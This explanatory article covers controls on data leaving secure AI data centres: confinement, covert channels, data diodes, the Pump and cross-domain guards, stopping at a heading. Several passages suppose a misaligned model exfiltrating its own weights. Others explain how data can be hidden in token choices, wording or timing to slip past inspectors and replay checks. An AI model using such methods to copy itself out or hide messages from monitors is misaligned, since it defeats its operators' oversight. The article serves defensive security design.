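# Controlling what leaves secure computing environments that hold sensitive AI models

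## What must leave a secure computing environment, and what must not

Egress control is the part of computer security that deals with egress, meaning any flow of information out of a protected environment, whether over a network, on a disk in somebody's bag or in somebody's head. The simplest policy is to allow none. This works tolerably well for some computers, whose owners can cut every network connection to the outside (an air gap) and lock the door. It doesn't work for a computer that runs an AI model for customers, because that computer has to send text out while keeping in the model itself, a very large and valuable file.

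### A data centre that serves a model

In a typical request, a user's question arrives over the internet at a front-end machine, which checks the account and passes the question to an inference server. This server holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and uses them to compute the response one token (a short word or a piece of one) at a time. The front end returns the text to the user. The machines along the path also record what they do.

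The sensible default is that a model's weights never leave the secure environment. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the operator's restrictions and without having paid to train it. Customers never need the weights, and although the operator may occasionally want to move them to another site, staff can plan for that. The weights are also very large. A model with a trillion of them, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

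Model outputs are tiny compared with the weights, and they have to leave constantly. A 500-token answer is roughly two kilobytes of English text, so the terabyte of weights is the size of some 500 million such answers. If a laboratory also does research in the same environment, test scores, charts and write-ups have to leave too, because they are not much use to anyone until they do.

Logs are a difficult case because they are necessary but can contain sensitive data. A line that gives a server's temperature is harmless, but a log of failed requests may contain what users typed, and the memory image that a server saves after a crash may contain part of the weights. Engineers need logs to diagnose faults, and auditors need records detailed enough to reconstruct a break-in. By 1985, US Defense Department manuals already called for a log entry at each access to a classified file and for a security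 supervisor to review the logs at least weekly.

### Who might want the weights out

The most familiar adversary is an outsider who has broken in over the network and taken control of an inference server. The intruder can read the weights, because the server needs them to run the model, and can change the software that sends the answers. Egress control is the remaining defence, and it tries to stop the intruder from moving a terabyte of weights to somewhere they can be used.

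An insider starts with more access than an outside attacker. An engineer or administrator may have permission to read the weights, carry hardware out of the building, or edit the rules of the filter that checks outgoing data. A control that one administrator can switch off does little against that administrator, which is why there is interest in rules that require two people to act together and in hardware that nobody can reconfigure through software.

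Training could also produce a model with aims its operator does not share, including running a copy of itself somewhere else. Such a model would not need to break into the output channel, because it already writes the outputs. If it only answers questions, it uses its weights but cannot read them as a file, so it may have nothing to smuggle out. If it also writes and runs code on the operator's machines, it may well be able to read that file, and it then resembles an insider who works very quickly. People disagree about how likely this is, but the defender's position is much the same either way, because a program that nobody fully understands has access to a secret and to an outgoing line. Computer security first faced that situation about fifty years ago.

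### No write down

In the early 1970s the US military wanted computers that people with different clearances could share. Bell and LaPadula, working at the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, modeled the problem mathematically in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). Their model has subjects (running programs acting for users) and objects (files and other data), each with a classification and a set of need-to-know categories. They define a compromise as access to information by a subject that lacks the clearance or the need to know.

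That definition leaves a gap. A program with a Top Secret clearance may read a Top Secret file. If it then copies the contents into an unclassified file, anybody may read the copy without breaking the rule. The second volume of the series closed the gap with the "*-property" (star property), which most people now call "no write down".

Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, the third volume, set out the reasoning. A subject that can read a high object and write to a lower one at the same time *might* put high information into the low object. If it did, the label on the low object would be wrong, and the system would no longer know what it was protecting. So the system has to forbid the combination of accesses, without waiting to find out whether the program copies anything. Write L(S) for the level at which subject S is currently working and L(O) for the level of object O. Under the 1974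 version of the rule, S may

- read O only if L(O) ≤ L(S);
- append to O, which means adding to it blind, only if L(O) ≥ L(S);
- write to O, which includes looking at it, only if L(O) = L(S).

A level consists of a classification and a set of categories, so "≤" means that the first level's classification is no higher than the second's *and* that the second level includes all of the first's categories. Information can therefore move only to the same level or a higher one.

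It matters that the rule binds programs as well as people. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, a primer on multilevel security, describes how a user with a low clearance could use a Trojan horse, which is software with a hidden function that its user would not have chosen, to trick a Top Secret user into releasing Top Secret information. Vetting people more carefully would not prevent this, because the Top Secret user is honest.

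In this scheme, an inference server breaks the rule because it reads the weights, which sit at the top level, and writes answers to members of the public, who sit at the bottom. Relabelling doesn't help, since every answer depends on the weights, and an answer with the same label as the weights could never go to a customer.

Bell's revision exempts "trustworthy" subjects from the rule, but only if someone demonstrates that they will not mix levels in the way described. It is hard to see how anyone could demonstrate this for a large language model and all the software around it. It is more promising to treat the server as untrusted, put something much smaller between it and the outside (a device, a short program, a person with a checklist), and try to show that this smaller part can be trusted.

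### The confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) addresses a similar problem in a commercial setting. A customer gives confidential data to a service, a program that somebody else wrote and owns, and wants to run it without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson pointed out that customers can complain about wrong answers when a service does its job badly, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

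Some of the escape routes on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read or sending the owner a message. The bill is less obvious. The owner must receive it to run a business, but the service can set the amount so that its digits encode data. If bills can range from $0.00 to $9.99, there are a thousand possible amounts, so each bill can carry almost ten bits. He thought that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take much more drastic measures.

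Lampson sorted the routes by which a program can leak information into three kinds: storage that one program can write and another can read, "legitimate channels" such as the bill, and covert channels, which were not designed to carry information at all. Forbidding the confined program to call any other program is sufficient to close them, but he called this total isolation quite impractical. A milder rule lets the program call others that are either trusted or also confined, but the program can still leak information through the bill.

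To stop a service from leaking data through its bill, Lampson proposed "masking", in which the customer, not the service, determines what goes into the channel. Purchase orders work this way. The vendor publishes a price list, the customer computes the amount due, and the vendor may refuse the job. Lampson added that a trusted intermediary could compute the amount from an exact specification. Because the service does not determine the amount, it cannot use the amount to send information. Replay verification, which recomputes a model's response on a trusted machine to check whether the server returned the right one, relies on much the same idea.

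He also mentioned an easier option for a customer who can tolerate some leakage: leave the covert channels open but bound their capacity. A bandwidth cap on an AI data centre applies the same approach to the legitimate channel.

The AI case reverses Lampson's roles. The secret belongs to the operator who runs the program, and the person waiting for the leak may be any customer. The difficulty is the same, because answers can carry leaked information just as the bill could, but answers are much longer than bills. A program allowed to send two kilobytes of free text can send 16,000 bits, and only some of those bits need to relate to the question.

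### Covert channels, steganography and entropy

Lampson's example of a covert channel is system load. One program alternates between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine detects the resulting changes in its own speed. The channel is noisy, but Lampson noted that a suitable code can get the message through reliably however small the effect is, provided it is not zero. The noise only lowers the transmission rate. An AI service could similarly send information by varying the pause before an answer, with a short pause for 0 and a long one for 1.

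Steganography hides information inside messages that look ordinary. Two correspondents might agree that a sentence with an even number of words means 0 and a sentence with an odd number means 1. They can then send hidden information over a permitted channel, and a censor who reads every word will find nothing wrong. This scheme carries one bit per sentence, and more sophisticated schemes carry more.

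How much better they can do is a question about entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a random outcome. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A prisoner is allowed to mail home a daily record of coin tosses, but secretly chooses the results instead of tossing. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, so the prisoner can send one bit per toss. If the message is encrypted so that it looks random, the record looks just like an honest one. If the coin is biased and lands heads nine times in ten, the record has to keep to that ratio, or a guard who counts will become suspicious. No code that keeps to it can average more than the biased coin's entropy, which is about 0.47 bits per toss.

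A language model usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution, and a sender can hide information in those choices. When one continuation is nearly certain, the choice has almost no entropy and can hide almost nothing. When a dozen words are equally likely, it can hide about three and a half bits. These limits apply only if someone checks the output against the model's true probabilities. Without that check, the sender can ignore the probabilities and use every token freely to carry hidden information.

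### How slow is slow enough

Designers tolerate covert channels mostly because closing them hurts performance. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply to Lampson that designers can close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seems to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. To stop programs from signalling by timing, the system would have to give each one a virtual clock that depends only on that program's own activity. It was unclear whether this was possible, because users also have a sense of time from outside the system.

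The US Defense Department therefore settled for limits on rate. They appear in the "Orange Book", the common name of its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*. According to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*, the criteria first came out in August 1983, and the department adopted them as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985. The chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* uses the term more broadly than Lampson did, so that it takes in hidden storage channels as well as timing channels, and it gives three figures:

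- Above 100 bits per second a covert channel counts as "high", and a system that holds classified or sensitive information at several levels should not contain one.
- Below 1 bit per second a channel is "acceptable in most application environments".
- Where a channel may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, the system should be able to audit its use wherever possible.

These figures are guidance for developers, who have to trade bandwidth against performance, and are not based on a calculation of harm. The figure of 100 comes from the approximate speed of many computer terminals at the time, on the reasoning that a system can hardly be called secure if it leaks data as fast as a commonly used device outputs it.

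The three rates do not take into account the size of the secret, which matters more than almost anything else for AI. Here is how long it would take to leak a terabyte of weights and a 256-bit encryption key at each rate, if the leak runs without interruption.

| Rate of leak | 1 terabyte of weights | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | about 2.5 million years | about 43 minutes |
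| 1 bit per second | about 250,000 years | about 4 minutes |
| 100 bits per second | about 2,500 years | under 3 seconds |

Limiting the volume of data that leaves can protect a large secret, but it does almost nothing to protect a small one. Even a channel rated "high" by the 1985 standard is far too slow for stealing the weights, while one too slow to need auditing can leak the key in a morning. Passwords are small too, and so are many ideas. A 1,000-character paragraph describing a training method is 8,000 bits, which takes a little over two hours to send at 1 bit per second.

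The left-hand column can mislead, because operators often keep encrypted backups of the weights, perhaps at another site with weaker protection. A thief who already has an encrypted copy needs to steal only the key, which is 256 bits rather than 8 trillion. The figure of 250,000 years therefore holds only while no encrypted copy is within the thief's reach.

### What a control can look at

Some controls restrict only the direction of data flow. The relevant example here is the data diode, a device whose hardware can carry data only one way.

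Other controls inspect the content of what leaves. Guards between classified networks do this with software, while research data centres use human checkers, who read results before a researcher may take them away. Apple also has to decide which log items may leave Private Cloud Compute, its system for running AI requests on its own servers. Inspection can catch a piece of the weights attached to a report, but it is unlikely to catch information hidden in the wording, such as a bit encoded by whether a sentence has an odd or even number of words.

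Volume controls limit how much data leaves, whatever the data means. The simplest is a bandwidth cap, and compressing model outputs lets the operator set a lower cap without cutting off users. Volume controls are the natural defence for weights, for the reason in the table, and they don't depend on knowing how a thief has disguised the data.

Replaying responses checks an item's origin by testing whether the authorised process would have produced it. This is meant to catch an intruder who has tampered with the server. It would miss a message that the model itself had composed, because recomputing the response correctly would produce the same message.

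Distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers, is a hard case for all of these controls because each answer travels in a permitted direction, contains nothing forbidden, may fit under the cap and comes from the real model. The answers transfer some of the model's ability even though the weights never leave. The SL5 draft standard covers only the weights, and combines several kinds of control around one isolated subnetwork. It is named after the highest of five security levels that the research organisation RAND has defined for model weights.

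## Data diodes: hardware that lets data flow one way

An ordinary fibre-optic link usually has two strands of glass. At each end, a laser sends light down one strand and a light sensor reads the other. To make a data diode, an engineer leaves out one strand, along with its laser and sensor. The sending side then has only a laser, and the receiving side has only a sensor. An intruder who takes over every computer on both sides still can't send any data the wrong way through the device, because software can't replace the missing hardware.

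Commercial diodes are expensive, which is partly why they are used mostly in nuclear power plants and on government networks that handle classified information. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, point out that anyone can assemble the hardware from standard fibre-optic equipment. Such equipment may shut a link down when one direction carries no light, so the builder has to disable that protection. Some vendors also sell "logical" diodes, which use a small operating system to enforce the one-way flow. These may work well, but their guarantee depends on the software being correct.

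Most network programs can't use a bare diode, because they send a request and wait for a reply before doing anything else. The usual solution is to put a proxy computer on each side, and the whole assembly then goes by the name of unidirectional gateway. NIST's *unidirectional gateway*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the software as copying databases and imitating servers and devices. A file upload might go like this:

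1. The user's program connects to the sending proxy, which imitates the destination server and gives all the replies that the program expects.
2. The sending proxy cuts the file into numbered packets and sends them through the diode without waiting for anything.
3. The receiving proxy puts the packets in order and compares the result with a checksum, a short number computed from the original file.
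4. The receiving proxy connects to the real server, in the role of the user's program, and delivers the file.

The user's program reports success as soon as the sending proxy has the file, whether or not the file reaches the server. A faulty or hacked proxy can therefore lose or corrupt data without the program noticing. But a proxy can't reverse the flow, so only the diode must be trusted to keep secrets in, and it is simple enough to inspect.

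### Sending without acknowledgements

On an ordinary network, the receiver acknowledges what it gets, and the sender resends whatever went missing. A diode prevents this by blocking the acknowledgements. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, note that the sender can't tell whether the receiving program has crashed, and may keep sending messages that will never be read.

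Story and den Besten wrote a small program to measure how many packets go missing. Most losses occurred because the receiving program processed incoming packets too slowly, which suggests that sending more slowly or giving the receiver a larger buffer would prevent many of them. They also found ways to reduce the loss on Linux and macOS without administrator rights, tested three existing open-source programs (netcat, UDPcast and lidi), and used what they had learned to write their own program, pydiode.

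The crudest remedy for packets that still go missing is to send everything more than once. Suppose a link loses one packet in a thousand at random. A one-gigabyte file needs about 700,000 packets of 1,400 bytes, so about 700 of them are lost. If the sender transmits the file twice, an average of about 0.7 packets are lost both times, and the file arrives complete roughly half the time. A third transmission cuts the failure rate to about one file in 1,400, but the transfer then takes three times as long as a single transmission.

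Error-correcting codes add less traffic than repeated sending. For example, after every ten packets, the sender can add an eleventh in which each bit records whether the number of 1s at that position in the other ten is odd or even. If any one of the eleven goes missing, the receiver can reconstruct it from the rest. This adds only 10% more traffic, but it fails when two packets from the same group disappear, and Story and den Besten found that losses often come in clusters. Designers can spread each group out over time, so that a burst of losses removes one packet from many groups, or use stronger codes that can rebuild several packets at once. Clustered losses also make the arithmetic for repeated sending too optimistic if the copies follow each other closely.

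None of this gives certainty. The receiver can use the checksum to detect a damaged file, but someone on the receiving side then has to phone and ask for it again. The call is also a return channel, though it is slow and involves a person.

### Pointing inward and pointing outward

A defence network that holds classified files would normally have its diode pointing inward, which enforces the "no write down" rule in hardware. Staff can import maps, news and software updates from the internet, but nothing classified can leave by the same route.

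A malicious program can pass through an inward diode as easily as a legitimate file can, and once inside it can delete files or wreck equipment. It can't send data back out through the diode, however, so an attacker outside can send it commands but can't see the results. To steal anything, the attacker needs another way to get data out, such as a memory stick, a careless employee or a forgotten cable.

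Nuclear plant operators have the opposite worry. They want engineers in the office to receive readings from the reactor, but they don't want anyone on the office network, including intruders, to reach the reactor controls, so their diode points outward. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), lecture notes on the security of operational technology (computers that run physical machinery), describe the standard arrangement. A database on the plant network collects the readings, the diode's sender reads from it, and the receiver writes to a replica on the business side. Office programs query the replica instead of the original.

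Official guidance on industrial systems mostly covers this outward orientation. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) offers a diode as an alternative to a firewall, which filters traffic by rules and can let it through both ways. Its example uses a common scheme that sorts a company's systems into numbered layers, from 0 (sensors and valves) to 5 (the corporate network). A one-way gateway between layers 2 and 3 may protect layers 0 to 2 from an attack that starts higher up.

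Some regulators require one-way hardware rather than offering it as an option. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires diodes at nuclear plants. In 2013, a French government working group ruled out firewalls for connecting the most critical class of industrial network, such as railway switching, to any less critical one, and allowed only one-way equipment.

A diode that only lets data out is a poor model for anyone with a secret to protect, because an intruder who gets in by another route, perhaps on a contractor's infected laptop, can send out as much data as the diode can carry. A reactor operator can accept this risk because readings such as the temperature of the cooling water aren't very sensitive. Even so, Stouffer and colleagues observe that firewalls vary considerably in how they control traffic leaving industrial networks, and they suggest that organisations consider making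 the outbound rules as strict as the inbound ones.

The newest national guidance, *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, appeared in January 2026. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the work, according to the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026). The guidance recommends that machines inside the industrial network start all connections, so that the network's edge doesn't have to accept any from outside. Outside parties who need access, such as a vendor doing remote maintenance, should go through an intermediary in a separate segment. The document presents these recommendations as goals, not minimum requirements.

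This advice resembles an outward diode, but a connection opened from the inside still carries data both ways. The advice is also meant to keep attackers out. A thief who is already on an inference server could use a rule that lets inside machines open connections to the outside to send out the weights, so an AI data centre can't rely on the industrial pattern to protect them.

### The Pump: acknowledgements with blurred timing

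Kang and Moskowitz, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, wanted to send messages reliably from a low network to a high one. The obvious compromise, a relay that passes only acknowledgements back down, leaves a covert channel. Each acknowledgement has the same content, but the high side controls when it goes out, so a Trojan horse there could signal to a partner on the low side by varying the delays.

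Their device, the Pump, sits between the two networks and has a buffer that holds n messages. When a message arrives from the low side, the Pump stores it and sends the acknowledgement itself. It then forwards the message to the high side and deletes its copy once the high side confirms receipt. As long as the buffer has space, the high side's timing doesn't affect what the low side sees. Once the buffer is full, the Pump can't accept another message until the high side takes one, so the high side controls the delay again. Two cooperating Trojan horses can fill the buffer on purpose and then signal through that delay.

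To find how much they can send, let θ be the shortest delay the high side can produce, in ticks of the system clock. A delay of θ means 0 and a delay of 2θ means 1. Write N(k) for the number of different messages that take k ticks. Since the last symbol took either θ or 2θ,

N(k) = N(k − θ) + N(k − 2θ)

This rule generates the Fibonacci numbers, so N(k) grows by a factor of about 1.618 (the golden ratio) every θ ticks, and the capacity is log₂(1.618)/θ, or about 0.69/θ bits per tick. Allowing delays of 3θ, 4θ and so on raises the capacity towards 1/θ. No delay can be shorter than the fixed overhead of an acknowledgement, O, so the worst case is 1/O bits per tick.

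The Pump defends against this by adding a random delay to each acknowledgement. It sets the delay so that the low side's average wait is about the same as the high side's average response time over its last m acknowledgements. An honest sender loses almost no speed, because it could not have gone faster than the receiver anyway, and the buffer rarely fills. A Trojan horse that signals by slowing the high side also raises the moving average, which slows its later signals. Kang and Moskowitz put the new worst case at 1/(n·O) bits per tick, so a buffer of n messages cuts the worst-case leak by a factor of n. If an acknowledgement takes 10 milliseconds, a buffer of 100 messages lowers the bound from 100 bits per second to 1. These are the Orange Book's thresholds for a "high" and an "acceptable" channel, respectively.

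If the random delay had a maximum, a Trojan horse could send a perfectly clear signal by waiting longer than that. Kang and Moskowitz therefore chose the exponential distribution, which has no upper limit. *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump in Mitigating Covert Timing* (2011) later analysed a specific signalling scheme and likewise found that it keeps a positive rate forever if the noise is bounded, but has a rate of zero and can deliver only a finite number of bits if the noise is unbounded. Kang and Moskowitz concede, however, that a real device has to cap the delay, or a message could hang indefinitely. Any Pump that is actually built therefore has bounded noise, though the limit may be very high.

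The factor-of-n bound is also less firm than it looks. Kang and Moskowitz derive it by analysing three ways of exploiting the Pump. For one of them, in which the high side signals by shifting the moving average, they write only that they "feel" the bound still holds. Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues object in *Covert Channel Elimination Protocols* that other strategies or combinations might do better, and they consider the exact capacity hard to calculate in general. The moving average is a many-bit number that originates on the high side and influences every acknowledgement the low side receives.

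Ogurtsov and colleagues also built the Pump and compared it with an ordinary store-and-forward relay at the University of Arizona. The Pump was 10 to 12% slower. They estimated that the covert channel through the ordinary relay carried about 33 bits per second, based on roughly a tenth of a bit per acknowledgement and one acknowledgement every 3 milliseconds. That estimate is probably too high, because they measured the 3 milliseconds in a run without covert signalling. With signalling, which used deliberately long pauses, the average delay was 25 to 31 milliseconds.

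Their own design, the Quantized Pump, is easier to analyse. Every T seconds its high half sends its low half exactly one bit, which means "raise the acknowledgement rate by a fixed step" or "lower it by a fixed step". Nothing else travels down, so the leak is 1/T bits per second and no more, provided that the two halves don't share a processor or some other component that opens a new timing channel. The price is memory. If the high side stops accepting data while the low side is sending at its maximum rate L, the rate comes down only one step R at a time, and the buffer has to hold

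½ · (L/R + 1) · L · T

If L is 100 kilobytes per second, R is 10 and T is 10 seconds, this comes to 5.5 megabytes of memory for a leak of one bit in ten seconds. Variants that lower the rate faster need less memory but carry less traffic.

*The Pump*, a set of slides by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck on the project's first ten years, reports that the laboratory finished a hardware version of the original Pump in January 2004 and that about 60 were in use at US defence sites, at $3,000 each. The protocol-specific software runs outside the device, in "wrappers" on the two networks. These wrappers don't need to be trustworthy, for the same reason that a diode's proxies don't.

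### Which AI data flows can go one way

An AI data centre has some traffic that suits a diode very well and some that doesn't suit it at all.

| Flow | Direction | Can it be one-way? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, code, software updates | In | Yes |
| Prompts | In | Yes, on a separate line from the answers |
| Model answers | Out | Yes, but the line is an exit |
| Logs | Out | Yes, but the line is an exit |
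| Interactive remote administration | Both | No |

Training data is the easiest case. It is bulky and needs no reply, and discarding a few damaged documents on the receiving side barely affects a training run. Code is harder because one missing packet can break a program, so the operator would want checksums and repeated sending, or else a Pump. The Pump's leak is far too slow to threaten the weights, but it could expose an encryption key, so a site that keeps such keys on the high side has more reason to prefer a true diode.

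The diode doesn't filter the data it lets in. Someone could still slip in poisoned training data or a program with a hidden function, and the program could stay inactive until there was a way to send data out.

A data centre that serves users needs a permanently open way out, because prompts can come in through an inward diode but the answers can't go back through it. The operator can add a second diode that points outward, but the pair then amounts to a two-way connection, and an intruder on the inference server can send out pieces of the weights in place of answers. The second diode does nothing to prevent this, so the design relies on a guard that filters content or a cap on volume to protect the weights. Separating the directions still helps somewhat. The outgoing line is meant to carry only answers, which makes a filter or cap easier to attach, and a fault in the machine that receives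 prompts doesn't automatically open another way out.

Outward diodes seem well suited to sending logs, and industry already treats this as a normal use. In a certification document for its optical diode, the manufacturer OPSWAT (2024) lists system logs and process readings as typical traffic. Inference servers could send their logs through a diode to an outside store whose software only adds entries. An intruder on a server could then send false entries or stop sending them, but couldn't log in to the store, read it, or erase the record of the break-in. Numbering the entries exposes gaps, although a short gap might be accidental if the link sometimes loses packets.

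A one-way line that carries logs out could also carry out the model weights. In 2019 a company demonstrated a one-way fibre link using standard 100-gigabit components. At 100 gigabits per second, a terabyte leaves in 80 seconds, and at one gigabit per second it takes a little over two hours. Logs need far less capacity, so the operator could cap the line at a low rate with little inconvenience. Without a cap, an attacker could send the weights out through the diode, even though it protects the logs that would record the theft.

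An operator could also put the log store in its own sealed room, with a diode carrying data in and no network connection out. Auditors would have to go there to read the logs. This would make the logs awkward to use, and somebody would have to control what information the auditors take out.

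## Guards that filter traffic between classified networks

A data diode pointing out of a secret network doesn't check what it carries, so it would let out a war plan as readily as a weather report. Armed forces need something more selective, because a headquarters on a Secret network has to share some information with allies and civilian agencies on less secret ones. They use a guard, a device that sits between two security domains (sets of systems that each follow one security policy, such as a single classification level) and passes only the messages that a policy allows. Official documents mostly use the term "cross domain solution", which can also include the equipment around the guard.

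Guards date from the late 1970s. An early one, the ACCAT Guard, let email out of a classified system only after a person had reviewed it. Later designs automated much of this review. Radiant Mercury, software developed by Lockheed Martin and used mainly by the US Navy, takes formatted messages from a classified network, removes or alters whatever the recipients aren't allowed to see, and sends the result to a network with a lower classification.

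### One position report, step by step

Suppose a Secret network tracks ships, and a navy wants to share their positions with a partner on a less secret network. Each report gives a ship's number, latitude, longitude, time, course and speed, along with a classification and the name of the sensor that found the ship. Only the sensor is really secret. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) has described in some detail the functions that a guard needs, and applied to this report they would look roughly like this:

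1. The sending program connects to the guard's high side, which faces the Secret network. The guard checks who is calling and ends the connection there, so no packet travels further in its original form.
2. A parser splits the report into fields. If the report doesn't split cleanly, the guard rejects it.
3. The guard compares each field with a schema, an exact description of a valid report. Latitude must lie between −90 and 90 degrees and speed between 0 and 40 knots, and nothing may follow the last field.
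4. The guard writes a new report from the values it has accepted. It leaves out the sensor, rounds the position, and uses its own spacing and field order, which destroys anything hidden in the original layout.
5. It replaces the Secret label with the lower one that the rules allow for a report without a sensor, and checks that the partner's network may hold data with that label. If there is a field for remarks, it also searches the text for forbidden words.
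6. If the policy requires human release, someone who knows the subject reads the report and approves or rejects it.
7. The guard's low side opens a new connection and sends the report to the partner. There is often a diode between the two sides, so that nothing can come back along the same path.
8. The guard records who sent the report, what each check decided and who released it.

The order of these steps can vary. The Australian Cyber Security Centre puts conversion to a clean format before the schema check, which makes sense for complicated files because the checker then has fewer formats to handle. If part of the guard fails, the usual rule is to stop all transfers until someone repairs it. The centre also advises against giving users security-related feedback when a transfer fails. An intruder who received detailed reasons for every rejection could work out the rules by trial and error.

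Labels mostly protect against mistakes. An intruder who controls a machine on the Secret network can label anything "unclassified". A digital signature can identify the machine or person that applied a label, but it doesn't prove the label is right. The schema and the rebuilding are more useful against a dishonest sender because they don't depend on what the sender claims.

### How a guard differs from a firewall

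A firewall mainly decides which connections to allow, though some now also inspect content. Once it allows a connection, it usually forwards the original packets. A guard instead terminates the connection, extracts the content, and sends its own version if the content passes inspection.

*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US Department of Defense presentation (Adam, 2024), describes a firewall as closing doors that are normally open and a guard as opening doors that are normally closed. A firewall generally connects networks at the same security level and lets many services through, while a guard connects networks at different levels and allows only a few services, such as email and file transfer. Commercial testing is enough for a firewall, but the US government tests guards itself.

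In an AI data centre, a guard has to work on unencrypted text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants guards to decrypt and inspect encrypted traffic, because otherwise an intruder could encrypt a stolen file and send it through. An operator therefore can't encrypt answers all the way from the inference server to the user's device and also have a guard check them in between.

### Raise the Bar and its four design rules

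Guards are attractive targets because an attacker who defeats one gets a path between two otherwise unconnected networks. The US National Security Agency (NSA) runs a programme called Raise the Bar to make them harder to defeat. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* page, the programme covers every cross domain solution that protects US classified information and every one for export. Green Hills Software, a supplier of operating systems, dates the first version of the programme's standards to 2018 and says a January 2022 White House memorandum required agencies to report on their progress towards meeting them.

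The office keeps its library of standards on Intelink, a government network, so public explanations of the design rules come mostly from companies that sell guards. The shorthand for the rules is RAIN, which stands for redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable.

Redundancy means that more than one filter checks the data, so that one flaw isn't enough to let a bad file through. Forcepoint's *Does Your Transfer Guard Raise The Bar?*, a vendor's checklist, interprets RAIN as requiring two independent filters for each type of data. If each filter misses one malicious file in a thousand and the misses are unrelated, both miss the same file only once in a million. But if the filters share software that causes half of their misses, both miss the same file about once in 2,000, which is only half as often as a single filter would.

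"Always invoked" rules out exceptions, such as skipping the filters for a trusted sender or for files that look harmless. "Non-bypassable" means that no physical or software route from the high side to the low side should avoid the filters, even if another component crashes or an intruder takes it over. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions* lists both rules alongside redundancy, and the same ideas appear in the Australian guidance.

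A guard must be on an official list, called the baseline, before anyone may deploy it on a Defense Department network. Laboratories test a new product in full. When it later changes, they test the changed parts, and if they find faults, they test the repairs. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, got its X-ARBITOR guard onto the list after an assessment that took months. Adam expects a new guard to take at least two to five years and cost millions of dollars, and recommends buying or modifying an existing one where possible. He notes that the NSA updates the requirements every year, so a guard that has passed still needs maintenance.

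None of the four rules specifies what the filters should look for. Two independent filters that search for the word "secret" will both pass secret information that doesn't contain that word.

### Australian and British advice on exporting data

Australia's security manual (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025) requires staff who export data by hand to check it for unsuitable protective markings. On SECRET and TOP SECRET systems, they must also validate digital signatures and search all text for keywords. Anything that fails goes into quarantine until someone has reviewed it. The manual also advises logging every transfer.

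For an automated guard, the centre's earlier guidance also recommends having different people administer the firewalls, the guard and the audit system, so that no insider can alter the whole path alone. It recommends limits on the size and number of messages, with an alert or a block when traffic exceeds them.

British advice has recently moved away from relying on a single device. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) presents "cross domain" as an approach to understanding and reducing the risks in an organisation's data flows. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the architecture as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones. The reasons for the change include more capable attackers and the use of AI to discover weaknesses.

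The NCSC previously published 13 principles, each describing a protection against one type of attack, UKAuthority reported. Six new principles replace them for new end-to-end designs, according to *Regulatory Outlook*, a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke. The older set will stay in use for assessing products in the medium term, but the NCSC is retiring its original design patterns for import and export.

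The two countries' documents partly cover different subjects, since the Australian manual covers what a clerk should check before a file leaves and the British guidance covers where an architect should put the checks. An AI company could start with the British approach and list every kind of data that leaves, then decide which kinds need free text. The Australian export checks would help mostly against honest mistakes, such as an employee attaching the wrong file.

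### Why a position report is easier to check than an essay

It is possible to count how much a dishonest sender could hide in the position report. Assume that the schema allows these values:

| Field | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ship number | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| Latitude, to the minute | 10,800 | 13.4 |
| Longitude, to the minute | 21,600 | 14.4 |
| Time, to the minute | 1,440 | 10.5 |
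| Course, to the degree | 360 | 8.5 |
| Speed, to the knot | 41 | 5.4 |

A program that invents every value can send about 65 bits per report. The guard can reduce this further by comparing successive reports. If the ship reports every ten minutes and can't exceed 40 knots, its next position must lie within 6.7 nautical miles of the last one. That leaves about 140 possible positions, or roughly 7 bits. The guard can fill in the time itself and calculate course and speed from successive positions. If it also sends the reports on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no information, the program can leak about one bit every 84 seconds through the reports of one known ship. This is slower than one bit in ten seconds, the rate above which the Orange Book recommends auditing, although a hundred ships would leak a hundred times as much. Radar or a passing aircraft can also contradict the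 false positions, which might expose the scheme.

Free text doesn't have a comparable list of valid values. A guard can remove invisible characters and standardise the spacing, but it can't change the words, and there are countless acceptable ways to word the same paragraph. It also can't reliably determine whether the meaning is secret. For example, "The convoy will be a day late" may reveal a plan without containing any forbidden word.

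Images can hide even more data. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million colour values, and changing the last bit of each makes no visible difference, so it can hide three million bits. Converting the picture to a format that discards fine detail would destroy data hidden this way, but a sender who expects the conversion can hide fewer bits in a way that survives it. Office documents can hide data in their text and images, and in other parts of the file. Logiq, a British supplier, warns that a technically clean file may still carry comments, tracked changes and embedded objects. A guard can take a document apart and rebuild it without these extras, but the visible text and pictures remain and can still hide data.

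The Australian Cyber Security Centre regards the ways of hiding data among valid data as effectively unlimited, so a guard that handles complex formats can slow a leak but probably can't stop it. Having people approve releases doesn't solve the problem either, because people are poor at spotting hidden content without technical help, and they get worse as messages become longer or more frequent.

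### The information barrier: releasing only yes or no

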